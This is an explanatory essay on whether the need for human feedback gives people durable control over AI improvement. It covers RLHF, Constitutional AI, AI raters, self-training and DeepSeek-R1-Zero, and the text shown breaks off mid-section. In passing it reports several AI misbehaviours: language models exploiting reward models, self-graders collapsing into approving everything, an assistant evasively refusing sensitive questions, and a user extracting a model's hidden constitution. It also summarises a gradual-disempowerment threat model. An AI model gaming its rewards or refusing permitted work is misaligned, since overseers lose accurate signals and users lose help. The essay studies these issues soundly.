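# Is Dependence on Human Feedback a Durable Point of Human Control over AI Improvement?

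## How human judgement enters AI training

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting what comes next in a text, one fragment of a word at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these models into assistants through several stages of training, and people have had a part in each. People wrote the text that a model first learns from. Later, they wrote sample answers for it to imitate and compared its answers to say which was better. These comparisons are human feedback, which means people's judgements of a model's outputs that developers use to train it.

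In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits the method with the success of ChatGPT. That success also suggested that people might have control over AI improvement. If AI systems can improve only while people keep telling them which answers are good, people can control the improvement by refusing to judge or by judging differently. Whether they have this control depends on how their judgements get into the model and on what else could replace those judgements.

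### The stages of training

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. The developer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that it gives a higher probability to the words that come next in the text. Nobody judges the model's output at this stage. The human contribution is huge, but it consists of text that people wrote earlier for other purposes. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a model given "What is the capital of France?" may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

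Supervised fine-tuning fixes most of this. The training objective stays the same, but the text now consists of prompts followed by good answers, so the model learns to answer. In the early projects, paid contractors wrote much of this text, so human judgement entered as demonstration, with the writers deciding what a good answer looks like. Some developers have since used models to write the examples instead. Tülu 3, an open training recipe that Lambert and co-workers published in 2024, used about a million examples at this stage, most of them generated by other models.

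Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is no single correct answer to write down. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning takes advantage of this. The model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

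These training methods differ in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from people's preferences. Developers can also have another AI model supply the preferences (RLAIF), or have a program check whether the answer is correct (RLVR). Lambert describes RLHF as only one part of what developers now do to a model after pretraining.

### From comparisons to a score

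RLHF begins with a person reading two answers to the same prompt. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The data contain only that preference, not the reason for it, which may have been accuracy, caution, or just the fuller reply.

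The developer next trains a reward model on many thousands of such choices. This is usually a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. To connect numbers with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

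P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same chance, because only the difference matters. A reward model's score therefore has no meaning on its own. Scores can be used to rank answers against each other, but not to tell whether any of them is good.

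Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the preferred answer. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the penalty is about 0.31 when the rater chose A and about 1.31 when the rater chose B, so an improbable choice moves the scores more than a probable one.

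In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards what scores well. Left alone, this process tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an imperfect copy of the raters' taste and the language model can find answers that exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a charge for drifting away from the starting model. For an answer y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximise (on average over the model's own answers) is

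r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ the probability that the starting model gave it, and β a number that the developer picks. If the new model is ten times as likely as the old one to produce some answer, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points of reward. A larger β ties the model more tightly to where it began.

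No person takes part in this last step. The raters have judged a limited sample of answers, and the reward model estimates how they would judge as many new ones as the developer can generate. The developer keeps the raters' judgements and can go on using them after the raters leave. The judgements do need some renewal, and developers can, and often do, collect new comparisons on the improved model's answers and train a new reward model.

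### InstructGPT: forty raters and a very large model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed how few human judgements RLHF needs. The researchers applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, and named the result InstructGPT.

The team hired about 40 contractors. For supervised fine-tuning it used 12,725 training prompts with written demonstrations. For the reward model it used 33,207 prompts, and for each of these a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A single ranking yields many comparisons, from 6 pairs for four answers to 36 for nine. Ouyang and colleagues do not give the total number of pairs, but it must lie between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million. Each contractor did about 830 rankings on average. The reinforcement-learning step used another 31,144 prompts without human labels.

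This is very little relative to the size of the model, but it had a large effect. Raters preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. The reinforcement-learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The training data were over 96% English, but in a few examples the team chose, the model also followed instructions in French and explained computer code.

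Plain RLHF made GPT-3 worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues repaired much of the damage by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the final training step. The raters seem to have mostly redirected abilities that the model already had. Lambert calls this view the elicitation theory, in which pretraining supplies the ability and later training draws it out. He expects it to hold for light training after pretraining and to fail for the newest large models, whose developers spend a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. InstructGPT is therefore good evidence that a few people can steer a large model, but much weaker evidence that models need those people to become more capable.

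The raters were mostly English-speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia, and any two of them agreed on about 73% of comparisons. They followed instructions written by the researchers, who also settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. During training, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation they reversed the order. OpenAI's customers also influenced the training, because they supplied most of the prompts used for ranking. The company had drawn those customers from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts.

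Another check bears on the raters' bargaining power, though the team ran it for a different reason. The team hired a second group through the same vendors, without the screening test, and used none of their work for training. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. This showed that the model had learned more than the quirks of the forty original raters, but it also meant that others could have done their job.

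### Does being needed give people control?

The best general argument that dependence on human feedback gives people control over AI comes from outside the study of training. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why large institutions serve human interests as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, and choosing what to buy. The other part, which they think may matter more, is that institutions cannot run without people. A state that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive, and its rulers have to consider that police and soldiers can refuse orders. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because no one has yet seen a society without it.

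Kulveit and colleagues argue that if states no longer need their citizens, they lose the incentive to treat them well, even if every law and election stays in place. Their nearest historical case is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and can give its citizens less attention. AI could put every state in that position by doing the work, earning the taxable income and staffing the security forces. Unions would lose their leverage over employers for the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues claim that dependence set limits on how states behaved, but not that it ever guaranteed decency, and they mention genocide among the things that dependent states have done.

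The argument applies fairly directly to AI training. A developer that needs raters must keep them willing to work, and a model will not learn a behaviour through RLHF if raters consistently mark it down. If the developer no longer needs raters, it may still ask their opinion but has less reason to act on it.

However, raters are less able to resist than this comparison suggests. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can see what the order would do, but a rater sees a prompt and some answers, usually without knowing where the prompt came from or how the model will be used. A company can also replace its contractors more easily than a state can replace its citizens. If human feedback gives control, someone better placed than the individual rater must exercise it.

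*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Human feedback is one place to test this assumption. If capable AI cannot do without human judges, those judges can interrupt its progress, and the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear might stall early.

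### Human judgement as a ceiling

Some prominent researchers want to end AI's dependence on human feedback because they think human judgement holds AI back, not because they want to escape human control. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). A rater usually approves or rejects an answer before anyone has tried it, so the model gets no reward for a strategy that is better than it looks. The rater's understanding therefore becomes an "impenetrable ceiling" on what the model can learn.

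They propose to replace such prejudgement with what they call grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the consequences of an action. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials-design program from the measured strength of its materials. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was good. An expert's approval of the recipe would not be a grounded reward, because it doesn't depend on how the cake turns out.

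Training on human judgement can probably take a model further than Silver and Sutton claim. They write that it cannot take a model beyond existing human knowledge, but a rater can recognise a good answer that he could not have written, which is the reason for collecting comparisons. Their successes also come mostly from games, where the rules define winning exactly, and they concede that agents of this kind did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. The essay proposes a research programme, though it has funding. Silver has co-founded Ineffable Intelligence, which aims at superintelligence by the methods of DeepMind's game-playing systems and which investors value at $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, whose goal, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It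 Again*, is agents that learn continually from their own experience "rather than from us".

People still have a role in the training that the essay describes. The world offers countless signals that could serve as rewards, and something has to select among them. Silver and Sutton suggest a second neural network. If a user asks to get fitter, the network combines heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjusts the combination based on the user's reported satisfaction. The agent learns mostly from the environment, while a small amount of human feedback determines what it learns to achieve. They think this would let people correct a badly chosen goal before it did great harm. They add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own for long periods.

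### Bottlenecks and leverage

That design reduces the amount of human feedback to almost nothing, but the feedback still has considerable influence. It therefore separates two properties that are easily confused, being a bottleneck and giving leverage. An input is a bottleneck if a shortage of it limits how fast capability grows. Leverage is the power of a person or body to slow, stop or redirect AI improvement by withholding or changing an input.

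A bottleneck may not give anyone leverage. Silver and Sutton note that real-world experiments such as drug trials take time, and that this may act as a natural brake on AI improving itself, but nobody can withhold time. Rating work can also give raters little leverage, even if it is indispensable in total, when it comes from thousands of people who do not know one another and whom a company can replace one by one. People can also have leverage without a bottleneck. Anyone could have written instructions for InstructGPT's raters, but the researchers' instructions mattered because OpenAI had given them the authority to write them, and changing a sentence could alter thousands of rankings.

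So the observation that people still judge AI outputs, or that they have stopped, settles little about control. Three questions get further, and they apply to any method of training:

1. Would gains in capability stop if people stopped judging?
2. What human input remains?
3. Who could withhold that input, or redirect it?

To turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, OpenAI used human demonstrations and rankings, customers' prompts and written instructions. Without human judges, GPT-3 would have kept its abilities and OpenAI could still have pretrained larger models, but much of the gain in usefulness would probably have been lost. The raters could have withheld their work, but OpenAI could have hired replacements through the same vendors. The power to redirect the model lay with the researchers who wrote the instructions and with OpenAI, their employer.

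## AI raters in place of human raters

OpenAI's forty raters worked from written instructions, and a language model can do the same. In RLAIF, the developer gives the instructions to a model, which reads two answers and picks one. The later steps can stay the same as in RLHF. Anthropic introduced the method in 2022 for one part of the raters' work, deciding which of two answers was less harmful.

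### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They started with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, which would help with almost anything. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, to take the place of raters.

The training began with the model correcting itself. The researchers gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In their example, the prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. They then told the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. When told to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advised against the hacking. The researchers ran this cycle four times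 for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, adding ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, asking for a revision without a critique first worked about as well.

The researchers then replaced the human rater with a model. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to a harmful prompt, and a separate model received both as a multiple-choice question, along with one of the principles. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities that this model gave to options A and B as the label, so a doubtful case could count as 60 to 40 instead of as a clear win. They combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness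 and trained one reward model on both. They then ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found the new one less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than an older model trained on human labels for both qualities. The new model also almost never dodged a question, whereas the older one often refused to discuss anything sensitive. Part of this advantage came from a change of instructions. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless answer, and they rewarded evasion. For the new tests, it told them to prefer an answer that explained its objections, so the older model was judged by a standard that its own raters had not applied.

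People also did more of the work than the word "constitution" suggests. They provided the helpfulness labels, wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and made about 18,000 comparisons to test the results.

### Human and AI raters compared

Because Constitutional AI mixed human and AI labels, it could not show whether AI feedback would be enough on its own. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They used preferences from the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 model to train the smallest version. For comparison, they trained the same small model on existing human preferences. Human evaluators then judged both models against a baseline that had been fine-tuned without reinforcement learning.

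| Human evaluators' verdict | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers judged harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The model trained on AI feedback tied with the model trained on human feedback, winning 50% of direct comparisons on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Both models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and evaluators tend to prefer longer ones. After a statistical correction for length, the two models' win rates against the baseline on summaries fell to 59% and 61%, which are still nearly equal.

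Lee and colleagues estimated that a label costs $0.06 from an AI model and $0.67 from a person, at 2023 prices and excluding the expense of training human raters. The AI figure includes asking every question twice, the second time with the answers in reverse order, because models tend to favour answers in a particular position. The smallest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, and the largest did so in 18%.

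The large model's choices matched human preferences on summaries 78% of the time, while people agree with one another on 73–77% of such comparisons. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the researchers kept only the cases in which the human rater was confident. More surprisingly, agreement with people poorly predicted the final result. On helpful dialogue, a reward model built from human labels predicted new human preferences 76% of the time and one built from AI labels only 68%, yet the assistants trained with them performed equally well.

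Google had tuned the versions of PaLM 2 used as AI raters to follow instructions but had not yet applied reinforcement learning to them, so their ability to judge summaries did not come from an earlier round of RLHF. It must have come from text and examples, much of it originally written by people. Human raters could not remove that ability by stopping work.

The experiments most relevant to human control also removed the larger model. When the smallest PaLM 2 rated summaries for a trainee of its own size, evaluators preferred the result to the baseline 68% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 71% achieved with the large rater. Lee and colleagues also tested direct-RLAIF, which drops the reward model and has the rater score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the rater assigns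 to each. If it assigns half its probability to 7 and half to 8, the answer earns 7.5 before rescaling. On helpful dialogue, the rater and the trainee began as exactly the same model, and evaluators preferred the trained version to the baseline 66% of the time.

### Why a model can learn from its own marks

That result seems puzzling, because self-training cannot create information that the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain it by supposing that a model has knowledge that its answers rarely express. A language model writes piece by piece, so finding the whole answer to which it assigns the highest probability is computationally intractable in the worst case. However, the model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, so it can recognise answers that it would struggle to find.

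A model can exploit this through what Huang and colleagues call "sharpening". It writes N answers to a question, scores them and keeps the best. Fine-tuning on the answers it kept then teaches it to produce such an answer on the first attempt. The model learns no new facts, but it shifts probability from its other answers to its best ones.

For this to work, a good answer has to turn up among the N. If the model produces one with probability p, the chance of getting at least one in N attempts is

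1 − (1 − p)^N.

Let p be the starting model's probability of producing its own top-scoring answer to a prompt. If p is 10%, 50 attempts have a 99.5% chance of including that answer. If p is 0.1%, the chance is about 5%, and most of the time the model can only choose among bad answers. The model must therefore already produce its top-scoring answer often enough, a requirement Huang and colleagues call coverage. They measure it by the average of 1/p over all prompts, and they prove that any method which only draws answers and checks their probabilities needs samples roughly in proportion to this average. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can need fewer samples, under further assumptions. Neither method helps if the scores don't track quality, and a model that is confident in its mistakes will learn to make them more reliably.

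How well models judge their own answers is something that Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured directly. They had each model answer every question 128 times and then mark the answers. The generation–verification gap is

gap = J(answers the model keeps) − J(all its answers),

where J is average quality, here the share of correct answers. A model that gets 40% of its answers right, and 50% of those it approves, has a gap of ten points. That is roughly what one round of training on the approved answers can gain.

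On mathematics questions, the larger models had a positive gap. With the more stable marking methods, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. This means that models pretrained with more computing power can gain more from marking their own work.

### Where self-marking breaks down

The smallest models that Song and colleagues tried gained nothing from marking their own answers. On trivia questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, even large models gained almost nothing. One with 72 billion parameters answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers by its own marks moved that figure by less than a third of a percentage point. Small sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, yet only the largest models benefited on them, with the same 72-billion-parameter model going from 9%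 to 26%. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of marked mathematics in pretraining but little marked sudoku, and could not reason well enough to make up for it.

Repetition soon stopped helping. The gap fell to nearly zero after two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to be right on the first attempt but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts. They were losing the rare correct answers that another round of sharpening would have needed.

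Research from 2026 finds similar limits, though mostly in small models. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters trained itself to get better at logic puzzles with two or three characters, but could not progress to puzzles with six to eight unless someone supplied the correct answers. In models of 12 billion parameters or more, self-training came closer to matching training with correct answers. The theoretical analysis in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) is more favorable to repeated self-training. It shows that a single round can fail badly when the starting model is weak, but that further rounds make the result depend less on the starting model.

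A model that grades its own answers can also become too lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves nearly every answer, regardless of quality. Because the same parameters produce and grade the answers, training can raise the reward through better answers or laxer grading, and ordinary reinforcement learning does not favor better answers. Developers can counteract this by adding a term to the training objective, but they have to know it is needed.

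A model's agreement with itself does not reveal its errors. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports an experiment in which a learner had to recover a hidden mechanism. Training on its own conclusions barely changed its performance, but accuracy reached 99% when an independent check tested randomly chosen conclusions. Both versions of the learner were perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted.

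*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from findings of this kind that self-improvement "consistently saturates". That is a fair conclusion about closed loops, in which one model both writes and rates the outputs with no outside input. But developers can open the loop by adding a stronger rater or a verifier, neither of which has to be human.

### Learning from a stronger model

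When the rater is a stronger model than the trainee, the trainee may be gaining from the rater's ability and not from feedback as such. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) examined the recipe then popular for open models. Developers fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained it on preferences from GPT-4, a much better model. The second step often raised the share of comparisons the model won by more than ten percentage points. But when GPT-4 wrote the example answers instead, models trained on those answers alone did as well or better, and adding GPT-4's preferences brought little or no further gain.

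They illustrate the reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's actions cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. A student that imitates the teacher lands near the 80th. A student that learns from preferences between its own actions improves, but still ends well short of the teacher. Its best actions hardly ever come up for comparison, so even an excellent judge does not fix what is again a coverage problem.

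GPT-4 also judged the final comparisons in the main experiments, and it may favour answers modelled on its own. Sharma and colleagues do not extend their claim to human feedback, because people compare answers more easily than they write them. They also accept that AI feedback may work well when the model being trained explores enough. Their objection weakens Lee and colleagues' main comparison, in which a large model rated answers for a small one, because training the small model to imitate the large one might have worked just as well. But it does not explain the 66% that a model achieved using its own ratings.

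The objection matters less for human control than it might seem, because training a model to imitate GPT-4 takes no more human raters than training it on GPT-4's preferences. It matters most to the developer of the strongest model, who has no stronger model to use and must rely on the model's ratings of its own output, outside checks or people.

An AI rater also passes on its faults to the model it trains. Lee and colleagues warn that training can amplify a rater's biases, and they would keep trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers out of ten, every model gave ten most often. A survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cautions that systematic biases may grow when one model both writes and judges. Every copy of an AI rater has the same biases, whereas forty human raters are unlikely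 to share all of theirs.

### Who writes the principles

Anthropic still trains its models with a constitution, though a very different one. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which announced the current version, Anthropic explains that Claude uses the document to produce data that can train future versions of the model, including example conversations, suitable answers and rankings of possible responses. AI is therefore still used to rate responses, as it was in 2022, and now also writes training material. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, counted over 35,000 tokens, or fragments of words, in the document. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with some hard limits such as a ban on help with bioweapons.

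For the harmlessness labels in Constitutional AI, human oversight consisted almost entirely of written instructions and a few spot checks. One episode shows how the two work together. With too much training, the model became preachy and began telling people who had sent it harmful prompts that "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers had to read the outputs to know what to reword. They then revised some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Human oversight was broader in the project as a whole, which used human labels for helpfulness, and in Lee and colleagues' study, in which people collected about 18,000 ratings to check whether the AI raters had performed well.

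Writing the principles gives people far more power to steer a model than rating does. On average, each of Anthropic's 16 principles governed about 11,400 comparisons, while each InstructGPT contractor produced about 830 rankings. Anthropic's researchers could also change a principle without recruiting anyone or collecting new human labels. One of their stated reasons for developing the method was to make such changes quickly.

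Whoever writes a principle has less control over how the model interprets it. An instruction to choose what a wise and ethical person would say depends almost entirely on the model's idea of such a person, which comes from its training text. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles in the revision stage had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. When Lee and colleagues had a model compare summaries, it agreed with human preferences 76% of the time if the prompt did little more than ask which summary was better, and 78% if the prompt gave detailed criteria and asked the model to reason first. Despite this small difference, evaluators preferred the model trained on labels from the more detailed prompt in 59% of direct comparisons, or 55% after correction for length. Human raters can also reward a quality that nobody has managed to put into words, which is impossible for someone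 writing a principle.

Refusing to write principles would do little to stop a developer. If a one-line prompt can do most of what detailed principles do, almost anyone can write one, and Anthropic has released its constitution for anyone to use without permission. The developer has the power because it decides which text to train on. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, but says that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it. People outside the company and several Claude models contributed to the text, so its authorship is not wholly human, but contributing to a draft does not give anyone a veto over its use.

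Outsiders can at least read the principles, unlike a private file of a hundred thousand preferences. But they saw the text used for Claude Opus 4.5 only after Anthropic had trained the model on it and released it. Willison recounts how a user, Richard Weiss, extracted much of the text from the model in late 2025. Anthropic published the document the following January. Bai and colleagues had written in 2022 that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop the principles they had improvised. Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's constitution but was speaking only for himself, suggested in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that official democratic processes might one day govern such documents.

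With AI raters, a developer no longer needs people to apply its rating instructions. Kulveit and colleagues describe rulers who had to consider whether soldiers would obey, and a developer that uses human raters must similarly at least find people willing to reward what it wants. Lee and colleagues warn that RLAIF makes it easier to train a model to produce convincing misinformation or hateful content. An AI rater might also refuse to reward such content, but that depends on its training, and the developer can choose a different rater.

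## Training on answers a program can check: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

For some tasks, a developer can score a model's answers without an opinion from a human or AI rater. If a maths problem has a known answer, a few lines of code can compare the model's answer with it. If the model has written a program, a computer can run tests on it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on scores from such a check, called a verifier. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to the Tülu 3 recipe and credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with making the method popular.

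In 2025, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by having a program check its answers. The model learned to reason through long problems without human demonstrations of reasoning or human ratings. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. The researchers deliberately skipped supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that human examples would limit the model, partly because people who write out a solution often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led them to it.

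A short template had the model write its reasoning between two markers and then give its final answer. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for following this format. A maths answer counted as correct if it matched the reference answer, and a program if it passed the tests. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. DeepSeek did not use a reward model for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit reward models in long training runs.

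At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps this comes to about 5.3 million attempts, all graded by rule.

The researchers tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest in which every answer is a number. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the human competitors' average. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the model answered each question 16 times and the researchers took the most common answer.

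The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. DeepSeek did not directly reward any of these changes. However, accuracy and length jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, so some of the improvement came from allowing the model to reason at greater length.

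### Learning from a group of attempts

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

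Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and two are correct. Counting only the reward for correctness, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the two correct attempts more likely and the text of the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

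A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts are correct. If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven are correct, each correct attempt gets +0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

Older algorithms commonly train a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. It also limits how far one update can move the model through clipping, which ignores any gain from changing a probability beyond a fixed band, and it applies a small penalty for drift like the one in RLHF.

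The method can teach little from problems that the model almost never solves, because a group of 16 attempts will seldom include a success to learn from. The coverage requirement that Huang and colleagues described for self-training therefore applies even with a verifier. DeepSeek-V3-Base could already solve some AIME problems, so the algorithm had successful attempts to reinforce.

### What DeepSeek added to make R1

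R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, and brought people back into the process.

The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the researchers collected thousands of prompts, had R1-Zero answer them, and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then imitated their rewriting on further examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says its motive was mainly commercial, since users prefer reasoning that resembles a person thinking aloud in the first person. It concedes that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

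DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these examples and ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language. That reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the output easier to read. After another round of fine-tuning on a broader mix of data, a final stage of reinforcement learning added two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on preferences from an AI rater, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair of answers four times. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit them.

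| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, correct on one attempt | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500, a set of maths problems | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces, rating in programming contests | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, preference for its answers | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The additions barely changed the maths scores but made R1 a far better assistant. Its coding improved too, but R1 also had further training on code, so the gain is weak evidence of the value of the human-edited examples. DeepSeek hardly needed human taste to make the model good at maths, though it did need it to make the model pleasant to use.

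### The human input that remained

People still supplied most of what the verifier relied on. DeepSeek's collection for this kind of training included 26,000 maths questions from exams and competitions, some at International Olympiad level, and 17,000 programming-contest problems. It also included bugs from real software projects, science questions and logic puzzles, some of which a program had generated. Each problem came with a reference answer or a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no easy way to check them, a difficulty that formal proof checkers address.

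For more than 7,000 contest problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases. Contestants unknowingly helped build the verifier, because DeepSeek used their submissions to filter these tests. It discarded tests that correct submissions failed and selected ones that exposed incorrect submissions.

Training can tolerate some wrong reference answers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. One of Meta's Llama models collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed, so this tolerance varies. Wrong answers also do steady damage when they match the model's own mistakes, and errors that a model can learn to exploit are more dangerous. But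 scattered mistakes or sabotage by the people who write the answers may do little to stop training.

A developer can also use fewer reference answers. A model can train on the answer that most of its own attempts reach, although such training tends to collapse in long runs. In another experiment in the review, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

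The largest human contribution was the text used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, which came to 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. It included a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that training on these let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the judgments of OpenAI's human raters may have slightly influenced R1-Zero, even though it had no human raters of its own.

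### Does the training add ability?

Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether RLVR creates new ability or only draws out what a model absorbed from human text. If it only draws out what the model absorbed, progress might still depend on people to write more text. That dependence is weaker if RLVR creates new ability.

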